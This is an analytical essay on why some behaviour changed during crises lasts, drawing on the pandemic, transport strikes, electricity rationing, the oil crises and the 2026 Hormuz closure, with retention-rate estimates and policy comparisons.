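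Mulholland and colleagues found that convenience and cost usually mattered more than environmental motives, even though 24 of the 30 participants had called climate change an immediate and urgent problem before the study began. In the first three rounds, the interviewers avoided framing their questions around the climate so that participants would not feel pushed towards green answers. The participants talked instead about their health, their families, the taste of fresh food and the money they saved. Some gave environmental reasons for buying local produce or eating less meat, more often in the later rounds.

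Two participants changed how they ate for reasons that had little to do with the environment. Faith, a care worker in Edinburgh, lost most of her shifts in the first lockdown and began to cook all her meals. She was still doing so in September because it saved money and gave her more energy, and she never mentioned the climate when she talked about food. Peter, who ran a small financial business in Elgin, also made his own lunches while he was on furlough, but he bought too much food and threw more away. When his clients came back in the autumn, they often gave him lunch, and he returned to his old eating habits. He was pleased to be wasting less food again because he was spending less money.

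## Why people keep or drop a changed habit

Faith kept cooking at home after the first lockdown, but Peter stopped. Researchers had studied such differences for years before the pandemic, using strikes, droughts and house moves. Their findings help explain why people kept working from home but went back to flying.

### How a temporary change can last

A disruption can break a habit, which psychologists define as something people do automatically when familiar surroundings prompt it. Whitmarsh, in *To get to net-zero, we need some behavioural changes*, gives the example of driving to work because it is eight o'clock. When the prompt disappears, people have to think about what to do, and some choose differently. This can work only for habitual behaviour, and only if people settle into a new routine before the old prompt returns.

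A disruption can also teach people about their alternatives. A commuter who has never tried another route may wrongly believe that hers is the fastest. If her station closes, she has to try another and finds out whether she was right. She still knows this when the station reopens, but it changes her behaviour only if the new route is better for her and she didn't already know that.

Equipment also helps a change last. A desk or a roll of insulation costs money once and then makes the new behaviour cheaper or more pleasant for years. People buy such equipment only if they expect to use it long enough to justify the price.

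Finally, some options improve as more people use them, which economists call coordination. Video-calling software, for example, is useless if nobody else has it. A disruption that affects everyone at once can move a whole group to an option that no member would have chosen alone, but the change lasts only if enough of them keep using it.

Other forces bring the old behaviour back. Most simply, the old option returns, and people who preferred it go back to it. Postponed demand can also push an activity above its old level for a while, as with the sofas in the earlier example. Old surroundings prompt old habits too. A man who enjoyed cycling during the lockdown may still drive on the first morning the office reopens, because he always used to drive at that hour.

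### People who had just moved house

The *habit discontinuity hypothesis* holds that efforts to change people's behaviour work better when a change in their lives has disrupted their habits. Verplanken and Roy (2016), in *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles*, tested it on 800 people in Peterborough, England. Half of the households had recently moved, and the researchers matched them with households that had not. A local environmental trust then ran a programme promoting greener behaviour for half of each group, according to SLRG's project summary, *HABiT (Habits, attitudes, and behaviours in transition)*. Everyone reported how often they did 25 things that affect the environment, at the start and eight weeks later.

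The programme changed behaviour more among the movers, even after the researchers allowed for people's earlier behaviour, intentions and values. The advantage seemed to last about three months after a move. The abstract gives no effect size, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the new behaviour lasted. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and those who had received advice may have exaggerated how well they followed it. But exaggeration could explain this result only if movers exaggerated more than the others.

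*Habit discontinuity, self-activation, and the diminishing influence of context change* (2016) uses survey data from 18,053 people in the UK. It starts from an earlier finding that people with strong environmental attitudes drove less than others, but only if they had recently moved home. This suggests that a disruption helps people act on values they already hold and does not give them new ones.

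Many researchers hoped the shutdown would disrupt people's habits, as moving house can. As restrictions eased, Whitmarsh wrote that new habits take two to three months to form, so most lockdowns had lasted long enough for people to form them. She also warned that people might return to their old habits without new infrastructure and incentives.

A stronger reason for doubt is that people who move house don't go back to the old one, whereas most people came out of lockdown into the same streets, shops and offices as before. The Peterborough experiment also tested whether advice works better after a disruption, not whether a disruption changes behaviour by itself, and few people received a tailored programme of advice in the spring of 2020. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect lockdown habits to last unaided.

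### A model with 100 people

A simple model shows when the length of a closure matters. Suppose an office closes and 100 people who have never worked at home have to try it. After a week, each of them knows whether they prefer home or the office. Twenty prefer home and keep working there when the office reopens, and 80 go back, so the retention rate is 0.2. If the closure did nothing except let people learn their preference, a year-long closure would give the same result, because everyone would have made up their mind after a week.

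Now suppose that 15 of the 80 would value working at home 20p a day more than working at the office if they had a proper desk and screen, which cost £300. They wouldn't buy the equipment while the office is open, because it would take 1,500 working days to pay for itself. While the office is closed, their alternative is the kitchen table, and the equipment is worth £5 a day to them, so it pays for itself in 60 working days. None of them would buy it for a week's closure, but all 15 would for a six-month closure. When the office reopens, they have already spent the money, so they keep working at home for the extra 20p a day.

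Another ten people would rather work at home only if at least 30 of their colleagues do, because meetings then take place online.

| People who keep working at home | After one week | After six months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who like it as it is | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Those who need equipment | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Those who need colleagues to do it too | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **20** | **45** | **45** |

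A longer closure therefore adds a great deal up to a point and nothing after it.

Coordination also makes the outcome hard to predict. If only 14 people had liked working at home as it was, 29 would have stayed there after six months, one fewer than the last ten needed in order to stay. With 15 such people, the retention rate would have been 0.40 instead of 0.29, so one person's preference would have changed where 11 people worked.

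### Two days without the Underground

A 48-hour strike on the London Underground, starting on the evening of 4 February 2014, forced some commuters to briefly try a different journey. It closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning. They compared commuters who changed their usual journey during the strike with those who did not.

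Once all the stations were open again, the diverted commuters were 5.7 percentage points less likely than the others to make their old journey. A second comparison covered 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. On the last working day in the records, a week after normal service resumed, the share who had switched was 5.4 points higher among the diverted commuters. About one in 20 of them had therefore kept a new route because of the strike.

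This estimate may be too high, because some of the people who changed route during the strike may have been more inclined to experiment anyway. Comparing people whose usual station had closed with everyone else avoids this problem, since commuters did not choose which stations closed. On that comparison, the difference in switching was only 2.6 points. The researchers still prefer the larger estimate, because the comparison does not count commuters who normally changed trains at a closed station as affected. The records also cover only a week after the strike, so some people who seemed to have switched may still have been trying out routes.

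Learning explains the result better than habit does. Two days is too short to form a new habit, and some commuters alternated between their old and new routes before settling on one. The effect also tended to be larger among the commuters most likely to be wrong about their best route, those who had been using slow lines or travelling where the Underground map distorts distances most.

On average, the strike shortened diverted commuters' later journeys by about 20 seconds out of 32 minutes. If the whole saving went to the one in 20 who switched routes, each of them gained between six and seven minutes. For the other 19 in 20, the strike only made two days' journeys longer. The switchers could have found the better route at any time. Larcom and colleagues calculate that not trying the most promising alternative for one day would have been sensible only if the trial cost a commuter more than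 £380. People seem to experiment too little, so forcing them to try something new can occasionally help them.

### Rationing electricity in Brazil

A much larger effect lasted in Brazil, where the government rationed electricity for nine months. In March 2001, after an exceptionally dry summer, the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams in the Southeast and Midwest were at their lowest level for the season in 40 years. Households in the affected regions had three weeks' notice before rationing began in June. Each received a quota, typically 80% of what it had used in the same season a year earlier. Heavier users faced fines if they exceeded their quotas, households that stayed below theirs could earn bonuses, and repeat offenders were threatened with disconnection.

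The South of Brazil had plenty of rain and no rationing, so *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies* (Costa and Gerard, 2018) compares electricity companies there with those in the rationed Southeast and Midwest. It uses monthly records from 1991 to 2014. Home electricity use in the two areas followed the same trend before 2001, so the South shows what similar households did without rationing. That makes it a more trustworthy baseline than a projection of past growth.

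Rationing cut home electricity use by 23%. Some of the saving disappeared over the next three years, but use then stayed about 12% lower until at least 2014, so just over half of the original saving remained twelve years after the policy ended.

Rationed households had also heard months of patriotic appeals to save power, which might have had a lasting effect too. The rules for people who had recently moved into their homes helped to separate the effect of the quotas from that of the appeals. Their quotas were based on their first three bills. Electricity use varies with the seasons, so similar households that heard the same appeals could receive very different quotas because they had moved in at different times of year. In billing records from Rio de Janeiro, between 36% and 56% of the extra saving caused by a tighter quota remained in the long run. Surveys suggest that people had changed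 their habits more than their appliances.

So much of the saving may have lasted partly because households could choose how to make it. A family could keep watching its favourite television programme and unplug a freezer it hardly used. Lockdowns gave people less choice because they closed the places people loved along with the ones they would not miss.

### Which savings lasted in Juneau

Juneau, Alaska, a town of about 30,000 people, gets nearly all its electricity from a single hydroelectric site. On 16 April 2008 an avalanche cut the power line. Diesel generators replaced the lost supply, but the price of electricity rose by 500% for 45 days. Leighty and Meier (2010) report in *Short-Term Electricity Conservation in Juneau, Alaska* that electricity use fell to 25% below its 2007 level. After the repair it stayed about 8% below that level, which gives a retention rate of 0.32.

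Another avalanche hit the same line in January 2009. Prices rose by 200%, and use fell to 12% below the 2007 level before settling at 10% below. People were already using 8% less when this second disruption began, so it added only four points to the saving, and two of those remained. The rate for the second disruption alone is therefore 0.5. Measuring both falls from the 2007 level gives 0.83, but that includes the saving people had already made.

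Leighty and Meier also asked residents what they had done in 2008 and whether they were still doing it eight months after the repair. Of those who had used power-saving settings on their appliances, 97% still did. The share was 52% for unplugging appliances, 43% for taking shorter showers and 33% for taking fewer showers. A power-saving setting stays on until someone changes it, whereas taking a shorter shower requires some resolve each time. However, the 97% overstates how well a changed habit lasted, because most of these people had already used the settings before the avalanche.

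People also found that they could be comfortable in cooler rooms. The average thermostat setting fell from 19.6°C to 16.1°C during the disruption and was 17.6°C eight months after it, so more than half of the reduction had lasted.

The survey is less reliable than the town's electricity records. Its 424 complete responses came from volunteers, who were richer and better educated than their neighbours. Two-thirds said they had installed low-energy light bulbs, an average of 12 each. The whole town would have needed about 100,000 bulbs to do the same, more than its shops had received, so the volunteers were either unusually keen or exaggerating.

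The disruptions lasted longer in Brazil and Juneau than in London, and retention was higher. But saving electricity differs from taking a different train in many other ways, so these three cases can't show how much the length of a disruption matters.

### What habits alone would do

Bambi, Ghilli and colleagues (2022), in *Habits and demand changes after COVID-19*, modelled how a lockdown affects demand for a service that has to close, such as cinemas, when another stays available, such as streaming. In their model, the strength of the streaming habit changes according to this rule:

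change in habit = φ × (current consumption − habit)

The number φ sets how quickly habits adjust, and the rate is the same whether they are forming or fading. Suppose someone who watches 10 hours of films a month at home starts watching 20, and that φ is 0.15 a month, a value the researchers use. After nine months, his habit has grown from 10 hours to about 17.4. If he then goes back to watching 10 hours, his habit falls to about 11.9 in another nine months.

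Streaming films at home can affect demand for cinema tickets in two opposite ways. It may make an evening at the cinema more attractive, for instance because people want a change. But a strong streaming habit may also leave people with less appetite for films anywhere, an effect called satiation.

If satiation is the stronger effect, people will return to the cinema only if tickets are cheaper, and a longer lockdown requires a larger price cut. After a long enough lockdown, the price no longer covers cinemas' fixed costs, so they stay shut. People then keep streaming, which strengthens the habit, and demand never recovers unless the government supports cinemas temporarily. If satiation is the weaker effect, demand builds up during the closure. In one numerical example, a nine-month lockdown leaves demand 4.9% above its old level, and ticket prices rise by 1.6% because cinemas can't expand.

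In the basic model, demand eventually goes back to its old level if cinemas reopen and their staff return, whichever effect is stronger. Habits alone produce a permanent change only if the old option disappears. The researchers chose most of the numbers to illustrate the possibilities, so the model can't show which possibility applies to a real industry. It also leaves out learning, equipment and coordination between users, so it is useful for showing how little a habit can do without them. Sales at American restaurants had passed their pre-pandemic level by mid-2021, roughly as the model predicts for a business that reopens.

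### Why home working lasted and reduced flying did not

Australia provides the best evidence on home working, because some states spent far longer in lockdown than others. All of them closed for about six weeks between March and May 2020. After that, local outbreaks largely determined which states closed again. *A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) compared office workers in the three most affected states and territories with those in the other five. The data came from a yearly survey that had asked about home working since 2002. The two groups had worked at home about equally often before the pandemic.

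The table shows how much the extra lockdowns increased the share of working time that people in each place spent at home. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| | Extra days in lockdown | Extra home working, 2020–21 | Extra home working, 2022–23 | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | 46 | 11.2 points | 2.1 points | 0.19 |
| New South Wales | 90 | 24.1 points | 8.9 points | 0.37 |
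| Victoria | 206 | 34.9 points | 12.3 points | 0.35 |

The 2.1 points in the Capital Territory cannot be distinguished from zero. Victoria had more than twice as many extra days of lockdown as New South Wales and kept more home working, but its retention rate was no higher. This resembles the model with 100 people, in which a longer closure adds little after a certain point, though three places are too few to show where that point lies.

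Data from the affected states also show signs of these mechanisms. Searches for "computer monitor" and "office chair" rose sharply there during the lockdowns. The share of empty offices in their city centres rose to 3.5 times its earlier level. By early 2023, nearly a quarter of their advertisements for office jobs offered home working, compared with about 15% elsewhere. Homeowners there who moved house in 2022 or 2023 settled about 60 kilometres further from the city centre than movers in the other states. These homeowners, and firms that had given up office space, no longer had the surroundings that would have prompted a return to the old habit.

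About half of the increase in people doing any work at home lasted, but only 11% of the increase in people working there all the time did. One would expect this if people had learned which parts of their jobs they could do well at home.

The lockdowns also cut spending on restaurant meals and transport in the affected states, but by 2022–23 the difference from other states had gone. People in the affected states were still working at home after the same lockdowns, so the length of a lockdown alone can't explain why one change lasts and another doesn't. The quick return to restaurants also makes it unlikely that people were still working at home mainly because they feared infection.

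Giving up holiday flights had almost none of these advantages. A family that spent the summer of 2020 at home learned little, because it already knew what home was like. It had no reason to buy equipment that would make staying at home better than going abroad, and having the neighbours at home too did not improve its holiday. Most people book a holiday deliberately, once or twice a year, so there was also little habit to break. When the borders reopened, people could fly abroad again and had a backlog of postponed trips to take.

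Business travel falls between the two. Companies and their clients had bought video-call software and learned to use it, so calls could replace some meetings for good, though they were a much poorer substitute for conferences or factory visits.

### What a forecaster could have predicted in 2020

An explanation like this is easy to fit to results that are already known. A fairer test is what a forecaster would have predicted with it in the summer of 2020. The findings from London, Brazil and Juneau were available by then, so the forecaster could have asked the same three questions about each activity.

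| Change in behaviour | Was it new to many people? | Did it involve lasting equipment? | Does it work better if others do it? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much of it lasts |
| Video calls instead of business trips | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some of it lasts |
| Buying groceries online | Yes | No | Slightly | Some of it lasts |
| Planning meals to waste less food | Partly | No | No | A little lasts |
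| Staying at home instead of flying on holiday | No | No | No | Flying returns |

The predictions for home working, business trips and holiday flights were right. The one for food waste is hard to judge because the result depends on the baseline. People kept buying online, but online sales in the United States are now about where the pre-pandemic trend would have taken them. The questions can show whether people will keep a new habit, but not whether they would soon have taken it up anyway.

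A simpler theory, that repetition alone makes a habit last, would have predicted less accurately. If habits take two to three months to form and lockdowns lasted that long, people should have kept eating at home and holidaying nearby as well as working at home. The return of flying is evidence against this theory, but few psychologists claimed that the new habits would last unaided. In 2021 a team from the universities of Bath and Cardiff named flying as a priority for cutting emissions, but wanted employers and governments to act quickly to lock in the greener habits. Flying's return is therefore not evidence against their advice.

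The three questions are more useful for ranking activities than for estimating retention rates. Retention rates in the earlier studies ranged from about 0.05 in London to just over 0.5 in Brazil. The rate of 0.37 for American home working falls within that range, but the range is so wide that most guesses would too.

Wishful thinking can also bias the answers. In 2020, someone who hoped that flying would stay low could have answered "yes" to the first question by arguing that millions of families were discovering holidays close to home. A forecaster who uses these questions in the next disruption should therefore write down her answers and reasons before the old options return.

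## What policy and investment made permanent after a crisis

Most of the people who hoped for lasting change in 2020 wanted governments to make it permanent, rather than relying on habit alone. They made a more careful claim than the third premise, that new behaviour lasts after a crisis if laws, prices or equipment change too. Earlier crises provide a test of this claim.

### Five crises on one scale

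The table compares how global fossil CO2 emissions changed in five crises. The figures for the oil crises are approximate, and the other falls come from CSIRO's summary.

| Crisis | Fall in world emissions | When emissions passed their earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| First oil crisis, 1973–75 | Under 1% | 1976 |
| Second oil crisis, 1979–82 | About 4% over three years | Mid-1980s |
| End of the Soviet Union, early 1990s | 3.3% | Mid-1990s |
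| Financial crisis, 2009 | 1.5% | 2010 |
| Pandemic, 2020 | 5.7% | 2022 |

The size of the fall in emissions during a crisis is a poor guide to what came afterwards. Emissions hardly fell in the first oil crisis, but their growth slowed from more than 4% a year between 1960 and 1973 to about 1.5% a year over the next twelve years. If they had kept growing by 4.5% a year, they would have been about 1.6 billion tonnes above their actual level in 1975 and 8.6 billion above it in 1985. With 1975 as the crisis year, the retention rate in 1985 (8.6 divided by 1.6) is more than 5.

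That rate is too high, because the world economy also slowed after 1973, partly for reasons other than oil. But with a baseline growing by 3% a year, the rate is still nearly 4. The gap widened after the crisis. There was no such break in growth after 2020.

The end of the Soviet Union led to a forced but lasting reduction in emissions. Russia's emissions fell by about two-fifths between 1990 and 1998, and in 2021 they were still around 30% below their 1990 level. Much of the old heavy industry had closed permanently. Millions of people lost their jobs or savings, so this is not a model to copy.

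The financial crisis produced the least lasting change. Emissions rose by 5.9% in 2010, more than cancelling the fall during the crisis, according to a 2012 paper by Glen Peters and colleagues. Governments had spent heavily to revive their economies, and China spent much of its stimulus on roads, railways and buildings, which require a lot of steel and cement.

### Why the oil crises left more behind

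Fuel prices are part of the answer. Oil became scarce and expensive in 1973 and again in 1979, and it stayed expensive until prices collapsed in 1986. For twelve years, anyone who bought a car, a boiler or a power station had a reason to choose one that burned less oil. The shutdown instead made fuel plentiful, because demand fell first. On one day in April 2020, the price of American crude oil for delivery the next month dropped below zero. A driver who had stopped commuting had no reason to replace her car with a more efficient one.

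Governments also passed laws that outlived the shortage. IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) dates the first energy efficiency regulation to 1975, and more than 130 countries now set minimum standards for energy performance. These standards cover over 80% of the energy used worldwide for cooling and industrial motors. In the 1970s, fewer than 20 countries had policies to diversify their fuels, compared with 150 today. Laws in countries that account for 95% of the world's oil imports require emergency stocks equal to between 16 and 90 days of imports.

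Standards for equipment save fuel slowly at first, but the saving grows. A lower speed limit that cut cars' fuel use by 5% for four months would save about 1.7% of their annual fuel. If a law made new cars use 30% less fuel than old ones, and drivers replaced a fifteenth of all cars each year, the saving would be 2% after the first year's replacements and would rise by two points a year to 30% after fifteen years. Some drivers would drive more because each mile costs less, which would reduce the saving but is unlikely to cancel it.

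The United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974, relaxed it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995. In 1975 Congress also passed a law to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars by 1985. The speed limit saved fuel only while drivers obeyed it, whereas a new car in 1985 used less petrol per mile whether or not its owner cared about saving it.

France began a large nuclear power programme in 1974, and by 1990 nuclear stations produced about three-quarters of its electricity. But some other countries replaced oil with coal, which emits more CO2 per unit of energy. The governments of the 1970s wanted to depend less on imported oil, and any benefit to the climate was a side effect.

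Governments can also weaken laws after passing them. According to the IEA, governments relaxed or delayed the rules for 30% of regulated energy use in 2025 and tightened them for only 17%. The biggest changes were to standards for passenger cars, above all in the United States. The agency expects the coverage and strictness of such rules to rise by 30% over five years, instead of the 50% it would have expected without these changes.

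### What became of the green recovery

Many campaigners hoped that government spending after the shutdown would bring the lasting change that the shutdown itself could not. Several groups counted how much of that spending was green. Oxford University's Global Recovery Observatory covered the 50 largest economies in 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the International Energy Agency kept their own counts. In 2022, Jonas Nahm, Scot Miller and Johannes Urpelainen published another in Nature, covering the G20 group of large economies.

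| Count | Spending it covers | Green or low-carbon share |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2020 | Recovery spending, $1.9 trillion | 18% |
| Oxford, 2020 | All pandemic spending, $14.6 trillion | 2.5% |
| IEA, mid-2021 | All pandemic spending, $16 trillion | About 2% |
| Nahm and colleagues, 2022 | G20 stimulus, $14 trillion | 6% |
| OECD, April 2022 | Recovery spending, about $3.3 trillion | 33% |

Estimates of the green share range from 2% to 33% mainly because they divide by different totals. Most of the money in 2020 was emergency relief, such as wages for furloughed workers, and a smaller part was recovery spending, which governments meant as investment in the future. The OECD's 33% is about $1.1 trillion. Dividing that by $16 trillion gives 7%, close to the result of Nahm and colleagues. The green share also rose over time as governments moved from relief to investment.

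The green share of recovery spending shows how far governments chose green investments when they had money to invest, and a third is a respectable figure. Judging whether the pandemic redirected the world economy requires the amount of money. The strong stimulus in Forster's recovery scenario required an extra 1.2% of global output, or roughly $1 trillion in a single year, whereas the OECD's $1.1 trillion was to be spread over several years.

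Nahm and colleagues calculated that about 16% of stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crisis was green, a larger share than in the pandemic. Emissions still jumped in 2010, so a green share of that size does not guarantee that emissions will fall. In 2021 the IEA projected that under the recovery plans of the time, emissions would reach a record in 2023 and keep rising, which is roughly what happened.

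Later judgements differ on how much the money achieved. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, argues that support for clean energy and support for fossil fuels largely cancelled each other out after both the pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In its view, this stabilised emissions but brought little structural progress.

The IEA estimates that the clean equipment installed since 2019 replaced about 7% of the world's fossil fuel demand in 2025, most of it coal, so "little structural progress" seems too harsh for the period as a whole. But the recovery packages don't account for all of this change. Solar panels and batteries were already getting cheaper before the pandemic, and between 2021 and 2025 private investment in power generation and grids grew twice as fast as government investment. As with online shopping, much of the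 growth would probably have happened anyway.

Some of the money has also proved temporary. Government spending on energy has doubled since 2019, to an estimated $405 billion in 2025, and the IEA links much of the growth to pandemic recovery packages. In 2025, the United States repealed some of its energy tax credits, China began to reduce its subsidies for renewables, and the European Union's recovery fund neared its planned end. Together, these changes cut expected yearly spending for 2025 to 2030 by a quarter, although the solar farms already paid for will keep running.

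### Temporary cycle lanes

In the spring of 2020 many European cities marked out cycle lanes with paint and plastic posts so people could travel without sharing air on a bus. In a 2021 study of the results, Sebastian Kraus and Nicolas Koch used daily readings from 736 bicycle counters in 106 cities to compare the change in cycling where cities built lanes with the change where they did not. This comparison largely removes the effects that all the cities shared, such as good weather or empty roads, which had inflated many other reports of a cycling boom.

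Within four months, the cities had built an average of 11.5 kilometres of temporary lanes each. Kraus and Koch estimated that the lanes increased cycling by between 11% and 48%, depending on the method of comparison. Even the low estimate is large for a few months' work. But bicycle counters can't distinguish new cyclists from those who used to ride on a nearby street, or show whether new cyclists would otherwise have driven. Kraus and Koch valued the health benefits at $1 billion to $7 billion a year if people kept cycling, but the study ended in the summer of 2020.

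Cities made some of their temporary pandemic cycle lanes permanent and removed others. Paris decided to keep about 50 kilometres. In Berlin, a court ruled against several lanes in September 2020 because the city had not shown that the roads were dangerous enough to justify them. A higher court let them stay during the appeal, and the city later made some of them permanent. The London borough of Kensington and Chelsea removed the lane on Kensington High Street after seven weeks, following complaints from residents and businesses.

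A temporary cycle lane therefore falls between a habit and a power station in permanence. It makes cycling easier while it is there, but a council can remove it overnight. It also lets a city find out who uses the lane before paying for kerbs.

### The oil crisis of 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz on 28 February 2026 gave governments another reason to ask people to travel less. About 20 million barrels of oil a day normally pass through the strait, a fifth of what the world uses. On 11 March the member countries of the IEA agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, which are part of a system that dates from the 1970s. On 20 March the agency published *Sheltering from Oil Shocks* (2026), which lists ten ways to use less oil.

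| Measure | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Three more days a week of home working, where the job allows it | 2–6% of the oil used by cars |
| Motorway speed limits at least 10 km/h lower | 1–6% of the oil used by cars |
| More use of public transport | 1–3% of the oil used by cars |
| Alternate driving days in large cities, by number plate | 1–5% of the oil used by cars |
| Car sharing and more efficient driving | 5–8% of the oil used by cars |
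| Efficient driving and fuller loads for lorries and vans | 3–5% of the oil used by road freight |
| Petrol instead of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) in cars that can use both | Nearly all the LPG used on roads in most countries, though petrol use rises |
| About 40% fewer business flights | 7–15% of jet fuel |
| Electric or other modern cookers instead of LPG | 5–15% of LPG-using households already have an alternative |
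| Better maintenance and flexible raw materials in industry | Up to 5% of the oil used in a plant |

These savings are small compared with the loss. Road transport uses about 45% of the world's oil. If cars account for 60% of that, as they do in rich countries, they use 27% of all oil. The highest estimates for all the car measures add up to a saving of 28% of the oil used by cars, or 7.6% of all oil. The highest estimates for freight, flights and industry add about three percentage points. The total is little more than a tenth of world oil use, or about half of what normally passes through the strait. Even this overstates the saving, because the measures overlap. A commuter who stays at home can't also save fuel by sharing a car to work. The IEA acknowledged that adopting all ten measures in every country would not replace the missing oil.

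### Orders to save fuel and cuts in fuel tax

Governments in Asia acted first and most forcefully, because most of the oil that passes through the strait goes there. On 9 March, Pakistan introduced a four-day week for government workers, a two-week school closure and limits on officials' travel. It also cut the motorway speed limit for cars from 120 to 100 km/h and the limit on national highways from 100 to 80 km/h.

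IEA's *Selected emergency demand-side energy conservation measures by governments* (2026) lists what other countries had done by 19 March:

- Sri Lanka closed public offices, schools and universities on Wednesdays, and rationed petrol with a quota for each vehicle.
- Myanmar made motorists drive on alternate days.
- The Philippines put public officials on a four-day week.
- Thailand encouraged home working, told public officials to avoid trips abroad and asked office workers to take the stairs.
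- Bangladesh closed its universities and limited fuel for vehicles.
- Denmark, the only European country among the 17 on the list, urged people not to use their cars.

Most governments preferred to make fuel cheaper. *How 60 nations have responded to the global energy crisis* (Gabbatiss, 2026) counted 185 measures by early April. At least 28 countries had cut fuel taxes, among them Italy, Brazil and Australia, and another 17 had capped prices. Only 23 measures were meant to limit the use of cars and other transport, and some of those were rewards rather than restrictions, such as free public transport in two Australian states.

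A fuel tax cut helps people who have to drive, but it also weakens the reason to drive less, which the OECD describes as the central dilemma of the crisis. The IEA lists five countries as both saving energy and making it cheaper: Ethiopia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. The Philippines, for example, shortened the working week for its officials to save fuel and also lowered the tax on it.

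### When the measures ended

On 19 June, Pakistan's prime minister approved the end of several of the measures, just over three months after they began (Farooq, *Austerity measures withdrawn*, 2026). The old motorway speed limits returned, but the government kept its restrictions on business hours (Dunya News, *Pakistan ends fuel conservation, austerity measures*, 2026).

In May, Delhi's government told its employees to work at home on Wednesdays and Saturdays. It withdrew the order on 4 July, saying the geopolitical situation had "practically normalised", according to IANS's *Delhi govt ends Work-From-Home policy as West Asia situation improves* (2026). It told departments to resume full in-person attendance, so employees who had come to like working at home on those days could not continue.

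Both governments lifted their rules when the danger seemed to be passing, much as people had gone back to restaurants when they felt safer, but the shortage wasn't over. In mid-June the strait seemed about to reopen, as the title of World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026) suggests. It was still closed on 12 August, according to CNA's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast again as Hormuz remains shut* (2026).

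### Why oil use fell

Oil emissions are expected to fall 1.9% in 2026. There is some evidence on the roles of high prices, shortages, electric vehicles and people's choices, but nobody has worked out exactly how much of the fall is due to each.

The first clue is the change in the IEA's forecast for oil demand in 2026, from growth of 0.93 million barrels a day in January to a fall of 2.5 million in September (Evans, 2026, *Global fossil-fuel emissions set to fall in 2026 amid Hormuz crisis*). Demand is now expected to be about 3.4 million barrels a day lower than in the pre-crisis January forecast, a gap of roughly 3% of world demand. The January forecast would already have allowed for the expected growth in electric cars, so this growth can't explain the gap unless the crisis sped it up or led people to drive their electric cars more.

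Electric vehicles explain more of the fall from the previous year's level, but probably still less than half. The IEA estimates that clean equipment installed since 2019 replaced about 3 exajoules of oil in 2025, or roughly 1.3 million barrels a day. That averages an extra 0.2 million barrels a day each year over six years. Even if the yearly addition is now twice as large, it would be less than a fifth of the fall of 2.5 million barrels a day.

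India and Japan provide the best evidence on price. Both governments fix the price of road fuel, and CSIRO reports that the closure of the strait did not reduce road transport emissions in either country. India's prime minister had appealed for responsible use of fuel, and Delhi had sent its staff home two days a week. If appeals alone could cut driving much, some effect should have appeared there. Growing traffic may have hidden a small effect, particularly in India, where total emissions are still rising. Japan's drop in oil use came from the petrochemical industry, so it is hard to attribute to anyone's habits.

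The Global Carbon Project says high prices and constrained supply probably explain the fall in oil emissions in countries outside the largest emitters. It expects emissions from international aviation to fall by 1%, partly because of reduced activity in the Middle East. Airlines could not fly as usual there, so this small drop is only weak evidence that passengers followed the advice to fly less. Total emissions in the United States are likely to fall by 1.3%, mainly because coal use is lower after a spike in 2025.

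Myllyvirta (2026) reports in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* that the country's oil use fell by 9% in that quarter, and by 16% in transport. He identifies electric vehicles and public transport as key factors. China had spent years building up its fleet of electric cars and its railways, so when petrol became scarce and expensive, people could switch to them at once without having to travel less. Carbon Brief expects China's oil emissions to fall by 4.6% over the whole year, the largest fall of any major region.

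Oil demand is already recovering. It was 5 million barrels a day below its 2025 level in the second quarter and 3.8 million below in the third, and the IEA expects a gap of 2.7 million in the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The retention rate, measured as the fourth-quarter gap divided by the second-quarter gap, would be 0.54, but fuel exports from the Gulf are still disrupted. The IEA attributes the slow recovery in road fuel to high prices, electrification and more efficient vehicles. The effect of high prices should fade as oil gets cheaper, but the effects of electrification and efficiency should last.

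Fossil emissions are likely to fall by about 0.15 billion tonnes in 2026, less than a tenth of the fall in 2020. Most of this reduction seems to be forced by high prices and shortages. The voluntary part is too small to identify.

### Pandemic methods in another emergency

Officials and journalists immediately saw the resemblance to 2020. The Star's *Asia looks to Covid-era playbook* (2026) describes governments considering the home-working policies and stimulus measures of the pandemic. When a reporter asked South Korea's energy minister about the IEA's advice on home working, he replied, "I think it is a good idea". But by 26 March, no country in the region had imposed home working on the general public. Governments had mostly changed the hours of their own employees, whom they could instruct without a new law.

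The pandemic made home working easier to adopt in later crises, because a ministry that had run on video calls for months in 2020 knew it could do so again. Governments turned to home working again in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Fortune (2026), Germany's economy minister then suggested one or two days a week at home, and about a million public employees in Sri Lanka had four-day weeks for three months.

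But several of these methods are much older than the pandemic. During the 1973 oil crisis, France lowered its speed limits, while Italy banned cars on Sundays and later made driving alternate between cars with odd and even number plates. So the pandemic added one useful method to those governments already had for emergencies, and they might well have acted in 2026 even if the pandemic had not happened.

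Between the emergencies, governments made little use of emergency fuel-saving measures against climate change. A motorway limit of 100 km/h would have saved about as much fuel in 2024 as in April 2026, and Pakistan could have kept its limit after June. In its 2022 plan, the IEA recommended moving from emergency steps to sustained measures that would make oil demand decline. Much of its advice was the same when shortages returned four years later.

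One explanation is that governments ask for sacrifices only when the danger is close. Another is that these measures are poorly suited to a long-run threat. They save a few per cent of the oil used by cars and annoy people every day, while an electric car can save far more without slowing anyone down. A government that leaves its speed limits unchanged and builds charging points may have made a sensible choice. The fuel-tax cuts are harder to defend on those grounds, because they also make electric cars less attractive.

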